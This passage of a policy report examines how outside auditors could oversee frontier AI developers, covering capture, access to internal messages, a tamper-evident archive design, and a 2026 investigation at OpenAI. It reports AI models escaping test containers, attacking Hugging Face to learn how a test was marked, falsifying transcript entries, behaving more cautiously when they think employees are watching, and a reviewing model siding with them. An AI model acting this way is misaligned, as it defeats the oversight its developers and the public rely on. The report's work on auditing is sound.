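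In one of them, the head of the team calls a deal between Goldman and a Spanish bank "legal but shady". After a meeting with Goldman about the deal, an examiner worries that hard questions might discourage Goldman from disclosing such things in future.

The New York Fed rejected her allegations and said that it judged staff only on their performance. A court dismissed her lawsuit. The recordings aren't enough to establish why she lost her job or whether she was right about the policy. But there was earlier evidence of the same problem. In 2009 David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, interviewed staff for a confidential report that the New York Fed had requested, and found that examiners deferred too much to banks and were afraid to speak up.

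The examiner had reason to worry about asking hard questions. Supervisors can't read everything, so they rely on the bank to point out what matters, and a hostile team may be told less. Capture can begin as a sensible effort to keep information coming. The temptation to avoid hard questions is stronger for an evaluator at an AI company who has no legal right to the information.

### Capture through familiarity

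Critics expect the same to happen at AI companies. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, who calls embedding auditors "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the staff drinks on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends.

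Some evaluators already have friends at AI companies. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR deserves credit for disclosing this. The field is so small that an organisation without such ties might have nobody able to do the work.

Bank and nuclear regulators have long tried to limit capture by rotating staff. The NRC has limited how many years a resident inspector may spend at one plant. Rotation loses some knowledge, since a newcomer may need months to learn how a company works, but an overseer can reduce this loss by staggering the moves. If two members of a team of six change every year, four always have at least a year's experience. Segarra's case supports bringing in newcomers, because she questioned things that her longer-serving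 colleagues had accepted. It also shows the limits of rotation, because those colleagues could overrule her.

A second team that reports to somebody else avoids that problem. With a $200 million fine and an auditor who reports 95 per cent of breaches, Alder faces an expected penalty of $143 million. That is more than the $130 million it would gain by skipping its safety tests, so it runs them. If after three years Cedar's staff have become fond of Alder and report only 60 per cent of breaches, the expected penalty falls to $90 million and Alder skips the tests. If a separate team then visits unannounced and finds 70 per cent of what Cedar's staff let pass, the overall chance of discovery rises to 88 per cent and the expected penalty to $132 million, which is just enough to make Alder run the tests.

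The second team could also examine one subject at every company, such as who can switch off a monitor. Inspectors who have just seen stricter rules at five other companies are less likely to accept Alder's as normal. At Davis-Besse, a visitor from a plant that changed its filters once a month might have asked why this one changed them every day or two.

Leicht expects capture to become less of a problem once the law requires evaluators, since they would no longer depend on the company's goodwill for access. The requirement wouldn't prevent capture through friendship with company staff, and he accepts that the government would have to oversee the evaluators too.

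### Cost and security

A permanent team of 20 people earning $1 million each would cost $20 million a year for one company and $120 million for all six signatories of the accord. The cost per company is much higher than the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues estimate at the higher levels, though they expect software to do part of the work. Twenty million dollars is 0.04 per cent of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year, but more than 3 per cent for Alder.

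Other industries pay for supervision through fees. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and large banks pay for their own supervision. If the fee rose with revenue, Alder would pay much less than the largest developers.

Supervision also creates a security risk because, as Wills warns, hackers could target supervisors who have access to a company's secrets. The usual response is to have evaluators study models on the company's premises and take no copies away. Giving six more people access adds little risk at a company that already trusts a large staff with its secrets.

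However, if Cedar's staff work on Alder's laptops, Alder may be able to see which files they open. It could then guess what they suspect and hide evidence before they ask for it. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that the company can't observe. For ordinary documents, Cedar could request far more than it needs so that Alder can't tell which file matters.

### Whether people can keep up

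AI may change too fast even for a resident team. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's July models 113 days after the date the assessment covered. By then, its doubts about the threshold could affect Anthropic's later decisions, but not what the company did with those models over the summer. The team had been working inside Anthropic for only a few weeks, so it may become faster.

Auditors need more than access. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that auditors need people to talk to. He thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. That may be too demanding, since the NRC doesn't match a plant's staff role for role. But six people clearly can't follow everything at a large developer. Auditors will need AI tools to read the logs, and some way to check that those tools don't miss or hide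 things.

Embedded evaluators who use employee accounts may also see a more careful model than the public does. Transluce found in August 2026 that frontier models adapt to the person they think they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length with employees of AI companies. Evaluators could compare how the model behaves under ordinary customer accounts, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

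A resident team has one advantage when time is short: it already knows the company's systems, so it could start testing on the first day. An auditor new to the company could use up Anthropic's whole 14-day wait negotiating a contract, learning the systems and finding the right engineers.

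## Inspecting internal communications

Auditors can work inside a company all year and still see only its formal records. The argument for letting them read internal communications as well has three premises:

- Some promises concern what a company's leaders knew or why they acted.
- Internal messages are often the best evidence of that.
- Companies don't volunteer messages that would damage them.

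If all three are true, an auditor who has to check such a promise needs a right to read the messages.

### How far the premises hold

Only a minority of promises depend on anyone's state of mind. One is in OpenAI's agreement with California, under which directors may consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. The good-faith exception in California's SB 53 also depends on state of mind. But an auditor could use usage logs to check whether Anthropic had kept to its 14-day wait, without reading any emails.

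Messages can also reveal facts that someone kept out of the formal records, such as an instruction to skip a test. This may be the better reason to read them, because it applies even to promises that have nothing to do with motives.

Messages are good evidence because people write them before they know how things will turn out. A witness interviewed a year later may have forgotten what happened, or have a reason to remember it differently. But colleagues joke, exaggerate and leave out what everyone in the conversation already knows, so an outsider can easily misread their messages.

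Hindsight can distort judgments of how managers handled warnings. Suppose the staff of a large developer send 200 written warnings a year, managers reject 150 of them, and two of the rejected warnings correctly predict an accident. Anyone who searches the archive afterward will find those two, and the managers will look reckless even though they may have been right about the other 148. An auditor who had read a sample of the warnings as they arrived could judge whether managers had answered them sensibly.

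There is good evidence that companies hold back damaging material. In August 2026, dozens of members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about recent security incidents, including the logs. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, reports that neither company released the logs. Casar, a Texas Democrat, also complained that Anthropic had not said how often models it used in-house had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year.

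The companies may have had innocent reasons for withholding the logs, since a full log of a successful attack could help the next attacker. The logs also record model behavior rather than managers' communications. Even so, companies that refuse to give Congress these logs are unlikely to volunteer their internal emails.

Interviews and whistleblowers are imperfect substitutes for reading internal messages. It is hard to know whom to interview without seeing who was involved, and whistleblowers come forward only when they choose to. This supports a right to read messages about the promises under audit, but not all of a company's messages.

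### What internal material has revealed about AI companies

In emails that the *New York Times* reported on in September 2026, two OpenAI employees warned top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the models had to come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), Business Standard's reprint of the article.

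The emails may matter in California's lawsuit because they suggest that executives had reason to doubt what OpenAI told the public about its oversight of such tests. OpenAI responded that it does its best to maintain safety and takes such concerns seriously, according to the Korean reporter 이 (2026) in *NYT “오픈AI가 가장 심각”…직원이 AI 보안문제 경고했지만 묵살?*.

The executives replied to the two employees, so they rejected the warning rather than ignoring it. They may have had other reasons to think the monitoring was good enough, and better monitoring might not have stopped the attack. It also matters which executives knew. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same article, adds that employees said Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, while Altman was not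 deeply involved. An auditor could have started with Brockman's and Stuckey's mailboxes before the attack.

Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins produced more evidence about motives. In private notes from November 2017, which became public in January 2026, Brockman considered telling Musk that the founders were committed to the nonprofit. He wrote that if they started a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes out of context. It also said that Musk had agreed in 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, and that he had wanted to control it. An auditor with access to OpenAI's email and chat would probably not have found the notes, because they were Brockman's own.

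Ilya Sutskever also answered questions under oath in the lawsuit about memos he had written to fellow board members in 2023, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) describes roughly seventy pages of Slack messages, personnel documents and commentary, which Sutskever sent as disappearing messages. The memos alleged that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors and deceived them about safety procedures.

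The board dismissed Altman that November, and he returned within days. A law firm hired to investigate then reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and in March 2024 OpenAI announced the firm's conclusion that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Sutskever and the law firm had both studied internal documents but reached very different conclusions, and the public saw only OpenAI's summary of the firm's review. This is a reason to require that whoever inspects a company's internal communications be neutral, as well as have access to them.

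Other facts from the case needed no interpretation. The House Oversight Committee (2026) noted in a letter to Altman that Brockman holds stakes in two startups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. A register of executives' financial interests would reveal these holdings without anyone having to read internal emails.

The evidence for a third case is thinner. Leicht wrote in September 2026 that when lawmakers send letters to a company, its own employees soon disavow the reply. He did not name the company, but he may have meant OpenAI, which had just answered Casar and another House Democrat, Doris Matsui, about the Hugging Face attack.

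OpenAI told House Democrats that it was working towards fully automatic shutdown (The Next Web, 2026). For now, staff who receive an alert pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Casar (2026) recounts in his follow-up letter that OpenAI pointed to a conference presentation, a blog post and outside assessments for further details. A week later, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) told OpenAI that new reporting and research suggested the operation was broader than the company had acknowledged.

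If employees did disavow the reply, they may have known something its writers left out, or they may have known only their own part of the company. An auditor could compare drafts of the reply with the comments of the people who checked it. If an engineer corrected a sentence and someone changed it back, the company would have known the sentence was doubtful.

### How financial firms keep and read messages

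For decades, American stockbrokers have had to keep their messages. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires firms to keep the communications they send and receive about their business, including internal ones, for at least three years, and to keep them easily accessible for the first two. Firms must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can alter or in a system that can reconstruct the original of any record that is changed or deleted.

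The recordkeeping duty depends on what a message is about. It covers a text about a trade even if the broker sent it from a personal phone, but not a lunch invitation sent from the firm's email. Because firms can't easily capture texts on personal phones, they usually approve certain apps for business and forbid the rest. The rule mostly doesn't cover spoken conversations, though dealers in swaps, a kind of derivative, must record phone calls that lead to a trade.

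Brokerage firms do most of the reviewing themselves. FINRA, the brokers' industry body, requires a licensed supervisor at the firm, or someone the supervisor delegates the task to, to review messages in proportion to the risk. Software typically searches for suspicious words and phrases, such as a promise of guaranteed returns or a request to continue on a personal phone, and firms also review a random sample. Merely opening an email doesn't count as a review, and the reviewer must record who reviewed which message, when, and what the firm did about it.

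SEC and FINRA officials see the messages when they examine or investigate the firm. They can demand whatever they think relevant, and a firm that doesn't hand it over commits a further offence.

This precedent from finance strongly supports requiring AI companies to keep their messages and produce them on demand. It offers less support for letting an outsider search them all year, because a financial firm's own staff do the routine reading. Under the same arrangement, Alder would decide which of its own managers' messages looked suspicious.

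### What the fines show

In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage business agreed to pay $200 million to the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for failing to keep business messages that employees had sent for years by text, WhatsApp and personal email. Managers responsible for enforcing the firm's policy on such messages had broken it too. The SEC said the missing records had affected its other investigations, because the firm had often not searched employees' personal devices when investigators asked for documents.

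In September 2022 other large firms agreed to pay about $1.8 billion for similar failures. By early 2025 the two agencies had fined more than a hundred firms a total of over $3 billion.

So requiring firms to keep messages isn't enough to keep employees on approved apps, even at firms with large compliance departments. Many employees probably switched for convenience, because their clients used WhatsApp or because they were working from home during the pandemic. Some were hiding things. The CFTC found that the head of a trading desk at Bank of America had told traders to delete messages and use Signal, an encrypted app that can erase messages automatically. We can't tell from the fines how common this was, because the relevant messages are missing.

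The regulators could at least punish a firm for having no record, without proving what the lost messages had contained. An auditor at Alder would need the same rule, or employees could escape scrutiny by deleting their messages.

A rough calculation shows how evasion can stop message audits from deterring a breach. With a $200 million fine and an authority that penalises three-quarters of the breaches that come to light, Alder runs its safety tests only if the chance of discovery is above about 87 per cent. Suppose an auditor who sees only formal records finds 80 per cent of breaches, and one who also reads messages finds 95 per cent. Reading messages then raises the expected penalty from $120 million to $143 million, and Alder runs the tests. If two-thirds of the revealing messages move to private apps, the auditor finds only 85 per cent of breaches, the expected penalty falls to $128 million,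 and Alder skips the tests.

Fines on firms may also be the wrong penalty for this, because bankers are far more likely to notice a penalty they pay themselves. JPMorgan earned about $48 billion in 2021, so its fine was about 0.4 per cent of a year's profit. The *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that Morgan Stanley had made some employees pay for using unapproved apps, in a few cases more than $1 million each.

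### Whether staff would stop writing candidly

If employees know that an auditor may read their messages, critics expect them to write less or to write for the auditor. There is some sign of this at OpenAI. According to the House Oversight Committee's letter, employees uneasy about a proposed investment in a company Altman had backed reportedly avoided a Slack channel set up to discuss it, because they worried about what they said there. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say their dismissal has left former colleagues afraid to speak, though OpenAI defends its decision to dismiss them.

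A change at the Federal Reserve gives better evidence. In 1993 members of the committee that sets American interest rates learned that the Fed had been keeping transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed then began publishing them with a five-year delay. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to compare what members said before and after this change. Less experienced members came better prepared, but they also became more likely to go along with others. Their evidence suggests that the better preparation mattered more than the increased conformity. A confidential auditor should frighten people less than publication does, though an auditor who can report a breach within a month may frighten them more than publication after five years.

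People can also be surprisingly careless about what they put in writing. In 2015 four banks pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to manipulate currency prices. Their traders had coordinated in an electronic chat room that some of them called "the Cartel", even though banks keep records of such chats. Staff at AI companies already write messages that may leak. In October 2026, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on a set of OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

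Inspection should also affect employees differently. An engineer who thinks a test is unsafe may write more warnings, knowing that an auditor could read them. A manager who wants to overrule the engineer has a reason to reply by phone. The auditor would then find many warnings and few replies. The missing replies would make the audit harder, but the auditor could use the unanswered warnings to decide whom to interview.

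Conversations that move from writing to speech are harder to audit. Managers can't run everything by speech, since instructions to AI agents, or to fifty engineers in several cities, have to be written down somewhere. But two executives can agree during a five-minute walk to let a test go ahead. Alder could record every meeting, but employees need somewhere to think aloud, and executives could still talk outside meetings. It would be more sensible to require a short signed record of each important decision, with the reasons and any objections. An executive could still sign false reasons, but the auditor would then have a specific statement to check.

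### Legal privilege

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal advice. Companies have good reason to value it. If Alder's head of safety asks a lawyer whether a test broke the law, both will be franker if they expect nobody else to read the answer. Under American law, a company that shows privileged messages to an outsider usually loses the protection, so anyone suing Alder could demand the privileged messages its auditor had read.

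A law Congress passed in 2006 lets a bank give privileged documents to its federal supervisor and still withhold them from everybody else. A similar law could cover AI auditors. A contract can't do the same, because it doesn't bind the courts or the people who sue.

A company can also abuse privilege. In the US government's antitrust case over Google's search engine, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 that Google had trained employees to copy lawyers into emails, often when nobody needed legal advice. Google had also let many employees' chats be deleted automatically after 24 hours unless somebody saved them. Mehta criticised these practices but didn't impose a penalty for them. Copying in a lawyer doesn't make an ordinary business message privileged, and privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so an auditor could still ask whether Alder ran the test. However, somebody has to separate real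 requests for legal advice from messages that merely copy in a lawyer.

### Privacy and employment law

Employers in the United States can generally read messages on their own systems if they have told the staff. Some states, including New York, require written notice. European law is stricter. In a 2017 case about a Romanian engineer's chat messages, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that courts must consider whether the employer gave notice, had a legitimate reason and could have used a less intrusive method. Several frontier developers have staff in Europe, so an audit with unlimited access could be lawful in San Francisco but not in Dublin.

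Some messages deserve protection wherever people send them. Staff use work chat to discuss illnesses, harassment complaints and pay, and to organise. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition about the pace of AI development, and a chat archive might contain the names of others who had considered signing. American law restricts employers' surveillance of workers who act together over their conditions, and an auditor who passed such names to managers could help a company carry out that surveillance.

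### Trade secrets and spies

Internal messages at an AI company describe the methods that competitors would most like to copy. A confidentiality agreement helps, but an auditor who has read about one company's training methods can't forget them when auditing a competitor. Most safety promises can be checked without seeing those methods, so the auditor could work without many of the messages that describe them.

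Spies are a more serious threat. In October 2026 US agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national then working as an engineer at OpenAI, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing reported in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), he also used an AI tool meant for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to work out who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. These are allegations, and Alfozan's lawyers did not respond to a request for comment.

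A complete, searchable archive of executives' messages would make that kind of search much easier. The same article reports that OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository, which may once have been complex enough to deter attackers but which AI agents can now sift through. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

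Outsiders can gain access to a company's internal communications even without auditors. Business Standard reports that independent researchers found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications. An auditor's archive would add to this risk, though it could be more secure than the systems it was copied from. But it would also put in one place material that a spy now has to search for across many systems.

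### A design in six steps

The example of Alder, the invented developer, and Cedar, its auditor, can show how an inspection system might deal with these objections. The example assumes that Cedar is neutral and has a right of access.

A law or regulator first gives Cedar, the auditor, a narrow list of subjects it may search for in the internal messages of Alder, the AI company. The list covers safety tests, release decisions, security incidents, changes to Alder's safety framework, and what Alder tells the public and officials about any of these. Cedar may not look for messages about pay, health, organising or ordinary product plans.

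Alder then has to store the messages so that tampering is evident. It copies every business message to an archive when somebody sends it and keeps the copy for three years. A program computes a short code, called a hash, from each message and the previous message's hash. Changing or deleting one message would change its hash and every later one. Each night Alder sends the latest hash to Cedar, so Alder can't rewrite last week's messages without creating a mismatch. Nobody can read a message from its hash, even if they steal Cedar's copies. After three years, Alder can delete the text and keep the hashes.

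Cedar's search software runs inside Alder's systems, in an area that Alder's managers can't observe, and the messages stay there. Suppose Alder's 1,000 employees each send 100 messages a day for 250 working days a year, which makes 25 million messages. If 1 per cent concern the listed subjects, the software examines 250,000. Suppose 250 of those point to a breach, and the software finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Cedar's staff then have about 2,700 messages to read, of which 225 point to a breach. At three minutes each, that takes one person three or four weeks.

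Cedar also reads random samples of unflagged messages to find out what the software misses. If it reads 3,000 and finds nothing, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a thousand unflagged messages points to a breach. But one in a thousand could still be nearly 250 messages, so a sample can show that the software is failing badly but can't rule out a single damning email. To look for one, Cedar needs targeted requests. If the computing records show that a test ended early, it can ask for everything the six people involved wrote about the test in the surrounding three weeks, but it must write down its reason.

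Messages to or from a lawyer go first to a privilege reviewer, a lawyer who works neither for Alder nor on the audit. The reviewer removes real legal advice and passes the rest to Cedar. If Alder objects, a judge decides. Cedar states in its report how many messages the reviewer withheld, so that readers can notice a sudden rise.

Finally, the system logs who ran each query, what they searched for, when and why. Alder can't see the log while an inquiry is open, because it would learn what Cedar suspects. An outside official reads the log every month, and Alder gets a copy when the inquiry closes. If a Cedar employee searched for executives' travel plans, which aren't on the list, the official would want to know why.

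Suppose Alder's records show two full months of tests before a release, and the software flags a manager's message: "Skip the long ones, we know how those go." Cedar requests the rest of the conversation. The privilege reviewer removes one paragraph in which a lawyer explains SB 53. What remains shows that the team left out four tests. The manager tells Cedar that the tests were faulty and always gave the same result. Cedar checks the earlier results and finds that two of the four were faulty and that the model's predecessor had failed the other two. Cedar can now report that Alder left out two working tests and prove it from the test records, without quoting the message.

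### Which objections remain

| Objection | What the design does about it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Staff stop writing candidly | Limits the subjects; managers don't get the messages Cedar finds | People may still write cautiously about safety, the subject where candour matters most |
| Talk moves to speech or private apps | Random samples and targeted requests can reveal gaps in a conversation | Cedar can't recover what nobody wrote down, or what somebody sent from a private phone |
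| Legal privilege | A separate reviewer removes legal advice | Without a law like the one for banks, showing advice even to the reviewer might forfeit the protection |
| Privacy and employment law | Excludes personal subjects; records each search and its reason | The software has to scan private messages in order to exclude them, which European law may restrict |
| Trade secrets | Messages stay on Alder's systems | Auditors remember what they read |
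| Spies | Cedar holds only codes; an official checks the searches | The archive itself is a target, as is the official who reads the log |

The design is strongest against the legal objections and the fear of prying auditors, and weakest against people who deliberately avoid leaving a record. The hashes prove that nobody has altered the archive, but not that every message went into it. Alder could forbid business on private apps and dismiss anyone who broke the rule, as banks do, but the banks' experience suggests that some managers would break it anyway.

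Even so, hiding a breach would become harder. Today a manager at Alder who wants to skip a test only has to tell the team. Under this design, the manager would have to tell them in person, trust all of them not to mention it in writing, and sign a false record of the decision. If one engineer typed a question about the missing test, Cedar would have a lead to investigate.

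## Access by invitation: the outside investigation at OpenAI in 2026

Cedar could follow up the engineer's question only because, in the example, it had access by right, which Alder can't refuse, narrow or end on its own. With access by invitation, the company decides whether the auditor comes in, what it sees and when it leaves.

The US National Transportation Safety Board has a legal right to enter crash sites, demand records and issue subpoenas. Manufacturers usually help with the technical work, but the Board writes the report and can remove them from an investigation. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash because the company had published information about the crash too early, and it continued the investigation without Tesla. Tesla said it had already withdrawn.

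Outsiders have mostly worked at AI developers by invitation. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit, partly because METR had signed confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was willing to allow much more.

### The terms

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into outside systems while the company was testing them. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July and eight days later agreed to let in three investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an organisation that works on AI safety. They set out the terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

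| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time on site | Two days planned; six in the end, over three visits |
| Dates in scope | 26 June to 13 July, chosen by OpenAI; nearly all the records date from 7 July or later |
| Questions | Seven, mostly about what the models did and why |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of the models' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the models sent one another |
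| People | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Not available | The model behind most of the activity; direct access to data on OpenAI's systems; OpenAI's own report before publication |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but not a general description of the scope and terms |
| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |

The two sides also agreed that the investigators would not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how well the company had investigated and responded. The investigators could therefore report very little about the company itself, though they could report a great deal about its models.

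An auditor who checks whether a company keeps its promises needs to know how the company operates. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but that its significance wasn't apparent to the leaders who handled a related incident in July. Whether somebody should have told them is a question about OpenAI's procedures, which the investigators had agreed not to examine.

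### What the return visits changed

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts that its own staff had selected. The investigators asked for more and received about 200, along with the full set of messages, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a list of the data they would need to be sure they had seen everything relevant. They also offered to publish without it, as long as they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose that option, saying it would need much more time to assemble the complete records, and invited them back to study what they had.

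During the second visit, the investigators tested how complete their records were. They took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the model run that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then collected nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and invited the investigators back. This time they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and believed they had identified the source of six more.

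The investigators learned from the extra records, and only on their third visit, that models had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though every case they found was a small and obvious test. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, their report would have been much weaker.

OpenAI deserves credit for running a check that showed its own data was inadequate, and then supplying better data. It also let the investigators process ten times as much text per minute as on the first visit. METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent.

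But each improvement needed OpenAI's consent. The investigators' main leverage was being able to tell readers what they had not seen. That may have helped, since a company that wants credit for an outside investigation won't want readers to learn that it covered only 30 per cent of the activity. A company that cared less about the credit could have kept the coverage at 30 per cent.

### What the investigators could not establish

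The investigators could not read most of what they received. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or fragments of words. If the average was three million words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 130 years to read all 1,300 transcripts.

The investigators relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two AI models involved in the attack, to do most of the reading. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to side with the models whose transcripts it read. The investigators never caught it lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them.

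The transcripts would be just as long if auditors had a right of access, but that right could let them stay longer and bring tools that the company under investigation had not built. They could then compare two models' analyses of the same transcript.

The investigators also couldn't run experiments on the model used by about 95 per cent of the participating agents, so they could not test directly whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not say whether the same agents had attacked targets unconnected with Hugging Face, because that was out of scope too.

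### OpenAI's report and its reasons

OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day the investigators published theirs. It covers events from April to July, including the weeks the investigators could not examine. OpenAI says that the investigators' work informed its analysis and that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings. The investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

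Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the models. The investigators outline those instructions in their report and say that OpenAI told each model to use only one permitted method. The two reports also emphasize different motives for the attack. OpenAI says a primary motive was to find answers to the test, while the investigators think the models attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was marked. If OpenAI had not invited outside investigators, readers would have had only its interpretation.

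OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a summary published the same day it wrote that they "should have". The summary's wording comes close to admitting a fault, while the report's describes a missed opportunity. An outsider who had been free to study the company's response might have been able to say which was right.

OpenAI gave the investigators reasons for several of the limits. It chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to one of the company's internal systems that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. To protect its intellectual property, it let them quote only thirty extracts from the models' reasoning, though their private report to the company contained more than a hundred. It had cut off access to the main model after the incident, and said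 its own researchers couldn't use it either.

Most of these reasons are fair. The extracts might help a competitor, and a company that has just lost control of a model has good cause to restrict access to it. The end date makes sense for a study of the attack on Hugging Face, but less sense for a study of whether OpenAI could control its models, because the models kept breaking into the company's own systems until 19 July. None of these reasons would justify leaving out how managers had responded. OpenAI's lawyers may have had another reason for leaving this out, since a company that expects lawsuits will not want outsiders to publish what its managers knew.

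### How independent the report was

OpenAI commented on the drafts four times. Besides redactions, it suggested changes to structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators accepted some of them. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. Any auditor whose work a company can redact should have to make such a statement.

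In a more troubling footnote, the investigators write that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. They were honest to admit this, but a reader can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been different.

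In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could decline to invite METR next time. Another thought the report was limited but much better than having only OpenAI's account. The first reader is right that METR has an incentive to please OpenAI, but the conclusion is too strong. The investigators disclosed the gaps in their evidence in great detail, and a report written to please the company would have been vaguer about them.

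A legal right of access would have freed the investigators from worrying about whether they would be invited back, but it might not have produced more evidence. California's attorney general had subpoena power and, by the state's account, still got little from OpenAI in two months. The investigators had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts within three weeks, presumably because OpenAI expected METR to be fair and expected the state to sue. A right of access is therefore worth little unless someone can enforce it quickly, such as a judge who can rule within days on whether a company must hand over a set of records.

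### The dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, about five weeks after the reports came out. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the incident.

On 8 October the three published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues write that they acted within the company's norms at the time, and they deny leaking information to a news site that had reported on the design of OpenAI's Astra model. They ask OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor what its models are thinking, and to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

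OpenAI replied the next day that the three researchers had committed a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both sides say the dismissals concerned the handling of information. Wang accepts that she opened a sensitive email meant for an executive. She says she had been given access to the executive's mailbox for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes.

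Accounts differ on why OpenAI dismissed the three safety team members and whether their conduct broke its rules. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports Korbak's account that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but did not put this in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its business interests.

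Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and Korbak and his colleagues have an obvious interest in how the story sounds. OpenAI may have good reasons for not publishing, including the privacy of the people involved. The two sides may also both be right about the rules. OpenAI may have had a clear general policy on sensitive information but nothing in writing about how it applied to an investigator the company had invited in. The letter says that staff were developing internal policies for the investigation "in real time".

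Whatever the true reason for the dismissals, METR had lost its main technical contact, and everyone still at OpenAI knew it.

### What an auditor needs from employees

The investigators needed employees to explain how OpenAI had put the data together. Without those conversations, they might have mistaken 30 per cent of the activity for all of it.

Suppose an engineer at Alder holds $2 million in shares that she would lose if Alder dismissed her. If she thinks speaking frankly to Cedar carries a 5 per cent risk of dismissal, doing so has an expected cost of $100,000, while telling Cedar to ask her manager costs her nothing. After Alder dismisses a colleague who often spoke to Cedar, she may put the risk at 20 per cent and the expected cost at $400,000. She will make that calculation even if Alder had an excellent reason for the dismissal, because she doesn't know the reason.

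She needs a way to speak to Cedar without her managers knowing. At nuclear plants, federal rules let government inspectors talk privately with workers, and let any worker approach an inspector in private. At Alder, Cedar could interview a random selection of staff every month, so that a calendar entry wouldn't reveal who had asked to talk.

She also needs to know what she may share. Alder could put this on one page:

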